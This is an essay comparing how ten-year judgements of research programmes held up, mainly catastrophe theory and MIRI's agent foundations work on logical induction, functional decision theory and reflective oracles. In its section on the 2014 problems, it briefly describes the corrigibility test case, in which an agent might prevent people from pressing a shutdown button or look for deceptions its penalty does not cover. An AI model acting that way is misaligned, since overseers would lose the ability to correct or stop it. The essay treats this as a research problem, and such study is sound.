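Catastrophe theory had a less clear-cut end than Hilbert's programme. Thom, a topologist at the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques near Paris, wanted to understand how a gradual cause can have a sudden effect. An example is a ball at rest in a valley while the landscape slowly changes shape. The ball usually moves a little as the valley moves, but if the valley becomes shallower and disappears, the ball rolls into another. In the theory, a function V called the potential gives the height of the landscape, and a few "control" quantities determine its shape.

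According to Thom's theorem, if there are at most four controls and the system has no special symmetry or coincidence, a valley can disappear in only seven essentially different ways. Two ways count as the same if smoothly bending and stretching the axes turns one into the other. *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics* (Rosser, 2003) describes the long history behind the result. Hassler Whitney had already found the two simplest types, the fold and the cusp, in 1955, and Bernard Malgrange and John Mather supplied rigorous proofs. With five controls there are eleven types, and with more than five there are infinitely many.

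The cusp was by far the most popular type. It has one variable, *x*, and two controls, *a* and *b*:

V = *x*<sup>4</sup>/4 + *bx*<sup>2</sup>/2 + *ax*

The ball can rest only where the ground is level, so the slope must be zero: *x*<sup>3</sup> + *bx* + *a* = 0. A valley disappears when it merges with the neighbouring hilltop. At that moment the curvature is zero as well, which gives 3*x*<sup>2</sup> + *b* = 0. From this equation *b* = −3*x*<sup>2</sup>, and putting that into the first one gives *a* = 2*x*<sup>3</sup>. Eliminating *x* leaves the curve on which all the jumps occur:

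4*b*<sup>3</sup> + 27*a*<sup>2</sup> = 0

On a chart of *a* against *b*, this curve has two branches that meet in a sharp point, or cusp, at the origin. There are two valleys separated by a hill when the point (*a*, *b*) lies between the branches, and only one valley when it lies outside them.

If *b* stays at −3, the branches lie at *a* = −2 and *a* = 2. When *a* starts at −3, the ball rests at about *x* = 2.1. As *a* rises to −2, a second valley appears on the far side of a hill, but the ball stays in the first. It drifts to about *x* = 1.7 when *a* is 0 and to *x* = 1 when *a* is 2. There its valley vanishes and the ball drops to *x* = −2. If *a* then falls, the ball stays on the negative side until *a* reaches −2, when it jumps from *x* = −1 to *x* = 2. Physicists call this dependence on the past hysteresis. If *b* is positive, there is only one valley, so the ball never jumps.

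### Dogs, wars and a prison

Christopher Zeeman, a mathematician at the University of Warwick, gave the theory its name and did the most to make it famous. "Catastrophe Theory", his 1976 article in *Scientific American*, suggested that the theory's most important uses might be in biology and the social sciences, and that it could give the "inexact" sciences a mathematical language.

Zeeman's first example was an angry dog. Rage makes the dog more likely to attack and fear makes it more likely to flee. A dog that feels both strongly is likely to do one or the other rather than remain neutral, so Zeeman placed it between the two branches of the cusp. If an attacking dog becomes steadily more frightened, it keeps attacking for a while and then suddenly runs away. A cornered dog that becomes steadily angrier holds back for a while and then suddenly attacks. Zeeman used the same diagram for a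 country deciding whether to fight, with threat and cost in place of rage and fear, and for a person who keeps feeling self-pity when offered sympathy but turns angry at a sarcastic remark.

Zeeman listed five signs of a cusp: two typical kinds of behaviour, sudden changes between them, hysteresis, a middle range that rarely occurs, and large differences that grow from small ones. He recommended considering a cusp model wherever more than one of these appeared. This made the theory very easy to apply, because sudden changes between two kinds of behaviour are very common.

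The article also contained physical examples, including a buckling beam and a cardboard disc that turns on a pin and snaps from side to side as one pulls a rubber band. For the disc, the potential is the energy stored in the rubber bands, which can be calculated. For the dog, Zeeman used the likelihood of each behaviour and supposed that some mechanism in the brain kept the dog at the most likely one. He admitted that the model could not yet be said to explain the dog's behaviour.

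The most ambitious attempt to use real data concerned disturbances at Gartree Prison in England in 1972. The Directorate of Psychological Services in London issued *A model for prison disturbances* (Zeeman, 1975), and a psychology journal published a paper on it by Hall, Harrison and colleagues (1976). Rosser reports that the model had two controls, "alienation", measured as punishments plus segregation, and "tension", measured as sickness plus applications to see the governor plus welfare visits. The points from the prison's records were supposed to lie on two cusp surfaces.

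Sickness reports are an imperfect measure of tension, because prisoners also report sick when flu is going around. Counting sickness as a sign of alienation instead, or leaving out welfare visits, would give different data points, and Thom's theorem provides no basis for choosing between these options. The theorem also allows any smooth bending of the axes, so it doesn't determine the cusp's position or size in the data. With so much freedom, being able to fit a cusp to the points is poor evidence that there is one.

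### The attack and the replies

In a 1977 *Nature* article, the mathematicians Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked the applications of catastrophe theory, and Gina Kolata reported on the controversy in *Science* under the heading "The Emperor Has No Clothes". *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (Sussmann and Zahler, 1978) took the war model of Zeeman and Carlos Isnard as typical. Sussmann and Zahler charged that the catastrophes merely restated that sudden changes happen, that the models used no deep mathematics, and that their assumptions were ambiguous or far-fetched. They also thought that Thom's theorem was inherently uninformative in applications and that simpler tools would do better.

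Some objections were more technical. The theory requires a potential, and many social systems may not have one. It also requires controls that one could in principle hold fixed while the system settles, so time cannot be a control. Many models used it as one, though John Guckenheimer had pointed out the problem in 1973. Thom replied that one could embed a catastrophe in a larger system that includes time, but Rosser thinks it would be very hard to tell in practice whether the conditions for this were met. Finally, the seven types cover only a small part of the ways systems can change suddenly.

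Michael Berry replied in *Nature* with *In support of catastrophe theory* (1977). Berry, a physicist, had applied the theory to the bright lines that sunlight makes on the bottom of a swimming pool, which is one of its best applications. The potential there is the time that light takes to travel, which follows from the laws of optics. Nobody can predict the exact shape of the ripples, so physicists need a theorem about the shapes that survive small disturbances, which catastrophe theory provides.

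The psychological models were harder to defend. Critics had complained that aggression is too complicated to measure on one scale. Ian Stewart, a colleague of Zeeman's at Warwick, answered that, by the theorem, two controls can produce a jump in only one combination of variables, even if a thousand variables describe a dog's behaviour. This is mathematically correct, but it assumes that the dog has a potential and that only two controls matter. Stewart acknowledged that nobody had managed to standardise a dog the way physicists purify copper and draw it into a uniform wire before measuring its resistance.

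In 1983 Thom wrote that the main complaint of Zeeman's critics, that the models were inadequate in practice, was "in essence well founded". He saw the theory as a way of understanding and classifying things, and had never much cared about fitting it to data.

### The review in 1982

Ten years after Thom's book, the US Navy paid for a review of catastrophe theory. Between June 1982 and August 1983, Johnson and Lacher gathered opinions from mathematicians, statisticians and university administrators on whether the theory could help to run organisations (*Catastrophe Theory*, 1983). The panel leaned towards supporters of the theory. It included Zeeman and Stewart, but Zahler and Sussmann are not on its list of participants.

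Even so, the review was fairly sober. Stewart wrote that the methods used in physics were "successful and sound", and that most models in social science were speculation about how the world might be. He knew of a few that had been tested by experiment and evaluated. He discussed three examples, about an underactive thyroid, fish defending their territory, and pictures that people can see in two ways, but none about an institution.

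Johnson and Lacher advised the Navy to spend almost nothing more on the mathematics of the seven types, because it was essentially complete. They recommended five to ten years of work on the statistics, which almost nobody had worked on, and three to five years of strictly controlled projects to test whether the theory was useful in social science. They advised that research on organisations should wait for the results of those projects. They also listed warning signs in proposals, including confusion between the model and reality and the hope of solving major problems "with relatively little effort".

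This was good advice, and giving it did not require foresight. The theorem was correct, and physicists had done work that depended on it. Social scientists had used the diagrams, but few had needed the theorem or tested a prediction, and after ten years the statistical methods for such a test barely existed. Without an impossibility theorem, nothing could settle the matter as Gödel had settled it for Hilbert's programme.

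Earlier judges had been more impressed. By 1976, within four years of Thom's book, the theory had been applied to stock markets, wars, prisons and animal behaviour. It had spread to other fields at a rate that Shannon's theory could hardly match. Even after the attack, a 1979 Navy report called the theory conceptually rich and said that it was far too early to dismiss it. Conference speakers were applying it to university budgets in 1980 and 1981, but the number of applications mostly reflected how easy it was to draw a cusp.

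New applications of catastrophe theory became rarer during the 1980s, especially in economics. The mathematics survived as part of singularity theory, which studies the places where smooth shapes fold or come to a point, and of bifurcation theory, which studies how a system's behaviour changes as its controls change. Mathematicians had been less excited about catastrophe theory than everyone else, and they turned against it less strongly.

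### Did the rejection go too far?

In a 2007 journal article, the economist Rosser accepts most of the criticism of the prison model but thinks that economists rejected much that was sound. In his account, they first overvalued catastrophe theory and then undervalued it, like a stock in a bubble. By then, hardly any leading economics journal had mentioned the theory for ten years.

His best case is Zeeman's 1974 model of stock market crashes, which has two kinds of trader. Fundamentalists buy when a share costs less than they think it is worth, and chartists buy because the price is rising. Prices move smoothly when there are few chartists, but the market can crash when there are many. Zahler and Sussmann called the model unscientific because the chartists did not have rational expectations, meaning that they did not make the best use of available information. Most financial economists at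 the time would have agreed. In October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 22% in a day, and models with several kinds of trader later became common.

Rosser is right that this objection was a bad one. But the later models support Zeeman's idea about traders, and few of them use catastrophe theory. Economists had known since the nineteenth century that a market can have more than one equilibrium. Most of the economic applications also used only the fold and the cusp, which Whitney had found before Thom's classification. (Rosser had a stake in the matter, having published catastrophe models himself.)

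Carl Walters used a fold catastrophe to study how much trout people could take from the Great Lakes without causing a collapse. Rosser cites this work against the common belief that the theory never had a practical use. In *Catastrophe models and the expansion method*, Casetti (1997) blames much of the hostility on overly simple applications that were not designed for statistical testing. The theory's name may have suffered more than its methods. For example, a 2003 study of polluted lakes by Florian Wagener used a type of cusp described in Thom's book without mentioning catastrophe theory.

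## Agent foundations from 2014 to 2026

MIRI published its agenda in 2014, so its first ten years ended in 2024. In that time its researchers worked out how to assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, proposed a decision theory that philosophers still dispute, and found a way for idealised agents to reason about one another without contradiction. By 2024, nobody had applied any of this work.

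### The problems set in 2014

Soares and Fallenstein wanted problems that few other people were working on and that allowed progress at once. The solutions had to help with aligned systems in particular, not just with intelligent ones, and the work had to be unsafe to hand over to AI systems. These were the main problems:

| Problem | What a solution would provide |
|---|---|
| Naturalised induction | A way to form beliefs about a world that contains the reasoner |
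| Ontology identification | A way to find what a goal refers to, such as diamond, in a model of the world |
| Logical counterfactuals | A meaning for "what if this program gave a different output?" when its code allows only one |
| Logical priors | Starting probabilities for mathematical statements that a computer can approximate |
| Vingean reflection | Grounds for trusting a successor smarter than its builder |
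| Corrigibility | A way of reasoning that leads an agent to accept correction because it may be flawed |

Researchers suggested a small test case for corrigibility, which is to write preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to press the button itself or to stop anyone else from pressing it. Penalising the agent for deception would not be enough, because it would then look for deceptions that the definition doesn't cover.

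The agenda already had one success in decision theory. Bárász and colleagues had written programs that read each other's source code and base their moves in the prisoner's dilemma on what they can prove about the opponent. Some of these programs cooperated without being exploitable.

The three best-known results of the following years address only some of the problems in the table. Logical induction deals mainly with logical priors, functional decision theory with counterfactuals, and reflective oracles with agents that are part of the world they reason about. None addresses ontology identification or corrigibility.

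### Logical induction

Someone who has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of π should give a probability of about 10% to the claim that it is a 7. Ordinary probability theory does not allow that, because it requires a consistent reasoner to be at least as sure of a consequence as of what implies it. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it in the logician's sense, so the reasoner has to be as sure about the digit as about 1 + 1 = 2.

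*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) solves this problem by treating probabilities as prices. Every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Each day the reasoner publishes its prices, and a slow but reliable theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements. Traders then buy and sell at the published prices. A trader is any strategy that a program can compute in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it needs on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

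A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents for ever. A trader who buys one share a day risks a few dollars before the proof appears, and after that gains 50 cents every day. Traders can also profit without knowing which statements are true. If the list shows that at least one of two statements holds, and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents, then ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10.

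The logical induction criterion is that no such trader exploits the market. A reasoner whose prices meet it is a logical inductor, and the criterion guarantees a good deal:

- Each price settles down. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high for ever.
- In the long run the prices obey the laws of probability. Provable statements approach $1, refutable ones approach zero, and statements that the axioms leave open end up somewhere in between.
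- The reasoner learns patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a program can quickly write down a series of theorems that take longer and longer to prove. From some point on, the price of the *n*th theorem is close to $1 by day *n*, even if its proof is thousands of days away.
- If no fast method can predict the digits of π, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare the third guarantee to G. H. Hardy's trust in Srinivasa Ramanujan. Once Hardy had checked enough of Ramanujan's unproved formulas, he had good reason to believe the next one.

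A logical inductor also comes to know its own prices and to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account by the same team, lists twelve properties that researchers have wanted from such a reasoner. The team designed the criterion to secure only two of them, that a computer can carry out the method and that traders cannot exploit it, and the other ten followed. This is good evidence that the definition captures something real, because a definition made to fit a list of desired properties would not normally yield others.

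The team also proved that logical inductors exist, by constructing one:

1. List every program that could act as a trader, and let the first *n* of them trade on day *n*.
2. Give each trader a budget, and scale down any trade that could lose more than the budget allows. Nobody knows in advance which budget a trader needs, so include a copy with $1, a copy with $2, and so on.
3. Combine them all into one fund, in which trader *k* with budget *b* has the weight 2<sup>−*k*−*b*</sup>. The weights shrink so fast that the whole fund can lose at most $2. But if any single trader would gain without limit, so would the fund.
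4. On day *n*, choose prices at which the fund's trades can gain at most 2<sup>−*n*</sup> dollars, however the statements turn out. Over all the days together, the fund then gains less than $1.

The fund therefore cannot exploit the market, so no trader in it can either.

For step 4 to work, the team also requires each trader's orders to change continuously with the price. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling, there might be no price that satisfies step 4. For example, traders should buy the statement "the price of this statement is below 50 cents today" at any price below 50 cents, where it is true, and sell it at 50 cents or more, where it is false. With continuous orders, a trader who buys at one price and sells at another must do nothing at some price in between, and the market can settle there.

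Nobody could use this algorithm. It finds each day's prices by trying one possible set after another, and it has to simulate more traders every day. The main difficulty, which faster computers would not remove, is that its guarantees concern the long run and nobody can calculate how long that is. Suppose someone could calculate, for any theorem and any distance from $1, a day by which the theorem's price must come within that distance. One could then test whether a statement is provable by searching for a proof while checking the statement's price against those days. Either the search would find a proof, or the price would settle below $1 and still be too low after one of those days. Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no such mechanical test for provability can exist.

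Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use". They compare their work to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can carry out. The basic idea of Solomonoff's theory, to consult many experts and reward the accurate and simple ones, is nonetheless common in machine learning, and they hope that logical induction will supply a similar idea for reasoning about logic. Their algorithm also has no way to prioritise some questions over others, so a user cannot make it focus on one conjecture.

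### Functional decision theory

In Newcomb's problem, an agent chooses between taking two boxes, A and B, and taking only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, while box B is opaque. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

Causal decision theory recommends the act that would *cause* the best result. Box B is already full or empty, so the agent's choice cannot change the chance *q* that it is full. Taking only box B is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so the theory recommends taking both.

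Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news. Taking only box B is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, while taking both boxes is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so the theory recommends taking only box B.

Evidential decision theory does badly in other problems. In one, smoking does not cause cancer, but a hidden lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and escaping cancer at $1,000,000. Refusing to smoke cannot remove the lesion, so she might as well smoke. But smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, so an agent following evidential decision theory would abstain.

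In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) want an agent who takes only box B and also smokes. Under their theory, an agent chooses the best *output of its decision procedure*. The predictor has an accurate model of that procedure, so her prediction matches the agent's choice for the same reason that two calculators give the same answer to a sum. If the procedure's output is "take only box B", the box is 99% likely to be full, so the expected payoff is $990,000. A lesion does not model anyone's reasoning, so the chance of cancer is the same whatever the procedure's output, and smoking adds $1,000. The theory also recommends cooperating with an exact copy of oneself in the prisoner's dilemma.

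With these sums, leaving box A behind has the higher expected value as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. But a predictor who is right 51% of the time may know only the agent's age and nationality, which makes her more like the lesion than like a second calculator. The theory needs a way to distinguish such cases.

### Blackmail, a bomb and impossible suppositions

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal. He recounts in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he recommended major revisions, and that the editors rejected the paper because it had already gone through one round. He thinks functional decision theory gives "insane" advice. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay $1, and you will never face such a threat again. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because blackmailers tend to avoid people who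 refuse. Schwarz replies that you should pay the dollar, because this blackmailer has not avoided you.

In *A critique of functional decision theory*, MacAskill (2019) describes an agent who must choose between two boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will kill her if she takes it. The right one is empty and costs $100. Long ago, a predictor simulated her and put the bomb in the left box only because the simulation took the right one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. Under functional decision theory, the agent should take the left box, even though she can see the bomb. MacAskill objects that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the better one.

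Defenders answer that one should judge a procedure by its results across every situation the agent might face. An agent who always takes the right box pays $100 each time, while one who always takes the left box pays nothing but dies once in 10<sup>24</sup> times, when the predictor errs. Unless the agent values her life at more than $10<sup>26</sup>, always taking the left box is the better procedure. The critics accept the arithmetic but say it is irrelevant, since the agent in the story is choosing a box and not a procedure. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from premises that the other accepts.

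For AI safety, the defenders may be asking the better question, because an engineer who designs an agent does choose a procedure. Schwarz agrees that one can ask what an engineer should build, but doubts that the answer is functional decision theory, because somebody might punish agents for using it. Yudkowsky and Soares would call that test unfair, because it penalises how an agent decides instead of what she is predicted to do, and one could rig such a test against any theory.

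This reply does not cover another of Schwarz's cases. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, he would probably not exist, so it tells him to have them. A defender can say that the man, by Schwarz's own description, values existing even in misery, so the theory gives him what he wants most. But he already exists, so this is the same disagreement as the one about the bomb. Schwarz would rather change the agent's goals than the decision theory. For example, an agent who follows causal decision theory but is too proud to pay will also deter blackmailers.

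Another of Schwarz's objections matters more for a ten-year review. A decision procedure is a mathematical function, so its output is a mathematical fact. To evaluate an option it will not choose, the agent has to suppose that this fact is false. In ordinary mathematics, every statement follows from a false supposition, so if the procedure had recommended both boxes, box B would be both empty and full. Yudkowsky and Soares need a way to suppose a falsehood without every statement following from it, and they acknowledge that they do not have one.

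MacAskill's complaint that the theory is indeterminate leads to the same gap. In his example, a foreign calculator shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. Whether it computes the same function as ours depends on what the sign means in that country, which can't be determined from the calculator alone. A defender can answer that the agent needs only her own beliefs about which outputs correspond, but then the theory needs an account of what those beliefs should be.

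A theory of logical counterfactuals, which was already on the 2014 list, is still missing. Functional decision theory explains why that problem is important and what one could do with a solution, but it does not solve it. Philosophers have at least taken the proposal seriously. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), which presents it, appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy*.

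### Reflective oracles

In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. If each tried to predict the other by running its program, each would simulate the other simulating it, and neither would ever finish. Even if they could finish, they could not both predict each other perfectly. If the first player were certain to choose heads, the second would foresee this and choose tails, and the first, foreseeing that, would choose tails too.

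*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) gives all the programs access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. A program can ask the oracle whether a given program, which may itself flip coins and consult the oracle, returns 1 with a probability above *p*. The oracle answers yes if the probability is higher than *p* and no if it is lower. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

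The oracle avoids contradiction by answering some queries at random. For example, a program can query the oracle about whether the program will return 1 with probability above one half, then return 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability *x*, the program returns 1 with probability 1 − *x*. When *x* is more than one half, the program returns 1 less than half the time, so the oracle should always answer no. When *x* is less than one half, the oracle should always answer yes. Only *x* = ½ is consistent, so the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability.

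An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. Let *u*<sub>0</sub> and *u*<sub>1</sub> be their expected values on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent asks about a program that returns 1 with probability

(*u*<sub>1</sub> − *u*<sub>0</sub> + 1)/2,

which is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. If action 0 is worth 1 and action 1 is worth 0.75, for example, the probability is 0.375, so the oracle says no and the agent takes action 0.

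In matching pennies, the two players' questions to the oracle refer to each other, and the oracle's answers are consistent only if each player chooses heads half the time. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents using such oracles always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is an oracle that leads to it. Game theory normally starts from a list of players separate from the rest of the world. Here an agent treats its opponents as an ordinary part of its surroundings, and the standard theory still follows.

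No computer can be such an oracle, but in 2016 Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that a program can approximate one, giving answers that become arbitrarily accurate if it runs long enough. Nobody can tell how accurate the answers are at any given moment, and logical induction has much the same weakness.

The central idea of both results is also the same, to allow a probability between yes and no where either answer would produce a contradiction. Garrabrant and colleagues suspect that this is a general way for limited reasoners to escape the paradoxes of self-reference. They are probably right, since it worked on two quite different problems.

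### Open Philanthropy's assessment

In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of MIRI's papers on agent foundations, and also consulted its own technical advisers. Some reviewers found parts of the work novel and impressive, but Open Philanthropy concluded that the research had little potential to reduce the risks from advanced AI compared with other technical work. It called this conclusion particularly tentative, and gave MIRI $500,000 that year.

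Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published a fuller assessment in 2017. By then, he and his colleagues had spent more than a hundred hours trying to write down the case for the research. He estimated a chance of about 20% that agent foundations would significantly help people build aligned AI if it reached maturity and little other alignment research took place.

He had two main reasons for this low figure. First, early advanced AI might not resemble the theory's idealised agents, especially if it arrived soon and looked like the machine learning of 2017, and he had found no case of anyone using a complete set of axioms for reasoning to design or repair a real AI system. Second, he thought that a promising theory would have won more support among AI researchers. Bad communication could explain part of their indifference, but the reviewers had evidently understood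 the papers, since they had described them accurately.

Dewey also thought that training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of was more promising than agent foundations. If that worked, agent foundations would have little left to add, so he lowered his estimate to about 10%. He still wanted somebody to fund agent foundations, because few others would and the stakes were high, and he considered MIRI about the right size for it.

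He thought much more highly of the decision theory. Conversations with a few philosophers who had studied it made him fairly sure that it was a significant advance, and he blamed its lack of supporters on social dynamics and poor communication. He saw that the same explanation could apply to the rest of the programme, but he had no comparable experts to vouch for that work.

Soares replied that MIRI did not choose problems by matching each one to a particular disaster. It worked on logical uncertainty because any system that reasons about the physical world will have to cope with it. He compared the mistakes he feared to a decision by the designers of the programming language C in the early 1970s about how to mark the end of a piece of text. It looked minor, but it has caused security holes ever since. The comparison illustrates well why early design choices matter, but it does not show that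 agent foundations would identify the right ones.

That October, Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because a machine learning researcher it considered outstanding had reviewed the logical induction paper very positively. This was the kind of outside support Dewey had found lacking, although it came from one person.

### MIRI changes course

By then MIRI was already moving effort to a separate, engineering-heavy line of research that it had begun in 2017. Soares described this work in a strategy update in November 2018. MIRI aimed to find new foundations for building AI that would not depend on gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's numbers to fit examples. It decided to keep the results private by default.

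In December 2020 Soares wrote that MIRI's 2017 project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as MIRI's main effort, and he was unsure whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the idea itself. His verdict did not cover agent foundations, though the two are easy to confuse because they involved the same people and both concerned "foundations". MIRI went on supporting some agent foundations research for more than three years afterwards.

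MIRI's decisions in 2024 did concern agent foundations. In January, Bourgon's strategy update put policy and communications ahead of research because MIRI's leaders now thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. By June, MIRI had parted with its agent foundations team because its leaders had too little hope in the research. It is unclear how much of their pessimism came from doubts about the mathematics and how much from the belief that too little time remained.

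Agent foundations was a small effort throughout. The 2016 logical induction paper has five authors, all at MIRI. If five people had worked on agent foundations for the whole decade, the total would be fifty researcher-years. The cost is harder to estimate because MIRI's spending figures include the private project and everything else the institute did. According to its 2024 end-of-year update, MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, with the peak in 2020.

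### The review in 2024

A judge in 2024 would have found real internal progress. In 2014 nobody had a satisfactory computable way to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and two years later MIRI had one, based on a single clear definition. Reflective oracles gave a partial answer to how an agent can reason about a world that contains others like itself. There was less progress on the other problems on the list. Functional decision theory still lacked the account of counterfactuals that it depends on, and the three main results had not advanced ontology identification or corrigibility. The two strongest results had appeared in 2015 and 2016, so a judge could fairly have asked what the following eight years had added.

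Few outsiders adopted the programme's ideas. Leike took up reflective oracles while finishing a doctorate under Marcus Hutter in Australia, but he worked on them with two MIRI researchers. Levinstein, a philosopher, helped publish functional decision theory in a leading journal, also with one of its inventors. The programme attracted capable collaborators, but there was little sign that other researchers needed its definitions for their own work.

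There was no application, and "Logical Induction" had not expected one from its algorithm. Dewey's doubts had held up well. By 2024 the leading AI systems were neural networks, and AI companies routinely trained them on human demonstrations and feedback. This was the approach he preferred, although it had not solved alignment.

No one had proved that the programme's aim was impossible. The known impossibility results rule out only particular methods. For example, no program can approximate the prior that Hutter and colleagues proposed, and no one can calculate how quickly a logical inductor learns. Researchers had avoided the first problem by choosing a different definition. The second will remain, but it does not rule out a more limited reasoner with useful guarantees about how fast it learns.

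On this evidence, the judge could have called the theorems correct and one of the definitions very good. It was harder to judge whether the work was worth pursuing. Dewey's 2017 position, that the work had a small chance of being useful and so justified a small programme, still seems reasonable. The case for prioritising it over other alignment research was weak, and MIRI itself no longer made that case.

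### After the tenth year

In early 2025, LessWrong users argued about whether ten years of agent foundations might be only a tenth of what the subject needs. If so, the lack of an application would not be surprising, and the programme would need another ninety years at the same pace, or nine with ten times the effort, assuming progress is proportional to effort. Nobody can check this fraction, because the 2014 agenda lists problems without estimating how much work each will take, and solving one does not show how much work the others need.

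Two papers from later that year improve the programme's record. The first concerns a problem that the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. Suppose players play the same game repeatedly, and each learns from experience what the others are doing. Kalai and Lehrer proved that the players will end up close to a Nash equilibrium if each initially gave the others' actual strategies some probability. They called this condition a grain of truth.

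The condition is hard to meet because the best reply to a set of strategies often lies outside the set. If a player considers every strategy that a program could follow, the best reply may be one that no program can compute. A small set can meet the condition. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, the players might consider only strategies that cooperate until a certain round or until another player defects, whichever comes first, and defect from then on. The best reply to such strategies is another of the same kind. But this example covers a single game with known rules, and for larger sets economists mostly proved impossibility results.

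The strategies that programs with access to a reflective oracle can follow form a large set that contains its own best replies. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein announced a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem using this set in 2016. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) says that the 2016 paper did not correctly state or prove a full solution. The new paper, which Leike and Taylor co-wrote, does so and also covers games whose rules the players do not know. In any game that a program can simulate, the probability that the paper's strategies play almost the best reply approaches 1, and a program can approximate these strategies.

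The manuscript is dated September 2024, so a generous judge might count it within the ten years. It is a substantial result on a question that came from economics, not MIRI. It also shows how slowly a small field checks its own work, since the gap in the earlier paper went unrepaired for about eight years.

The second paper, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), is the best evidence of outside adoption so far. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, most of them at Google, wanted a theory of learning among several AI agents. Standard methods train an agent on past experience and treat it as separate from its surroundings. This works poorly when other agents around it are learning too, because the past is then a bad guide to the future. The paper's agents instead predict their own actions along with everything else.

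Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what others like it will do. In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, it expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates. This expectation did not have to be built in, because the agents begin by favouring simple descriptions of the world, and a world with two copies of one program has a shorter description than a world with two unrelated programs. To prove that the agents can consistently predict one another, Meulemans and colleagues need the grain of truth. They get it by using reflective oracles, which they call a "landmark mathematical construction".

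One co-author has said that the team drew heavily on Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's work on embedded agency, meaning agents that are part of their own environment, and on Leike's work with reflective oracles. He also credited Kalai and Lehrer, and his own group's experiments on systems that predict their own actions. The team had done most of its work before it learned of Wyeth's paper. His account is much stronger evidence than a citation, because researchers with a different purpose found that they needed the programme's ideas. However, the group of researchers involved is still small. Hutter co-wrote both papers, and both build on AIXI, his model of an ideal learner.

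The Google team was also selective. Its agents reason according to evidential decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares had set out to replace. The team's stated purpose is to give AI agents better social abilities, such as cooperation and negotiation. Soares and Fallenstein had wanted tools that would help with aligned systems in particular, not with intelligent systems in general, and it is not clear which kind this work provides.

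The paper offers its agents as a theoretical model of current AI systems, which can also predict both their observations and their actions. But its results are theorems about idealised reasoners, so it is not an application either. After it came out, the same author said that the team would work more closely with Wyeth on the questions raised by the two papers.

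## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Five of the six programmes are old enough that we can compare a ten-year verdict with what happened later. The table counts people as outside adopters only if they needed a programme's definitions or theorems for their own work, not if they just borrowed its vocabulary.

| Programme | Internal progress | Outside adoption | Application | Impossibility theorem | Later history | Was a fair verdict right? |
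|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computability theory, 1936–46 | Answered its central question within months | Little, but McCulloch and Pitts needed Turing's definition | Designs for stored-program computers, none yet built | Yes, as the founding result | Became a basis of computer science | Yes |
| Information theory, 1948–58 | A central theorem, later with rigorous proofs | Kolmogorov and other mathematicians | Almost none | Yes, with a proof of what remains possible | Space probes from 1968, codes near the limit from 1993 | Yes on the theory, but nobody could judge the timing |
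| Graphical models, 1982–92 | Went from trees to networks of any shape | Statisticians | One small commercial system | Only for the worst case | Two decades of wide use, then deep learning took over | Yes on the theory, but nobody could foresee deep learning |
| Hilbert's programme, 1921–31 | Looked strong, but relied on a flawed proof | Gödel | None | Yes, against the original aim | Proof theory and other by-products | Yes in 1931, no in 1930 |
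| Catastrophe theory, 1972–82 | A complete classification | Physicists, few social scientists | Sound in physics, mostly untested in social science | None | Social applications faded, the mathematics survived | Yes |
| Agent foundations, 2014–24 | Strong on logical uncertainty, weak on corrigibility | Very little | None | Only for particular methods | Google researchers used reflective oracles in 2025 | Not yet known |

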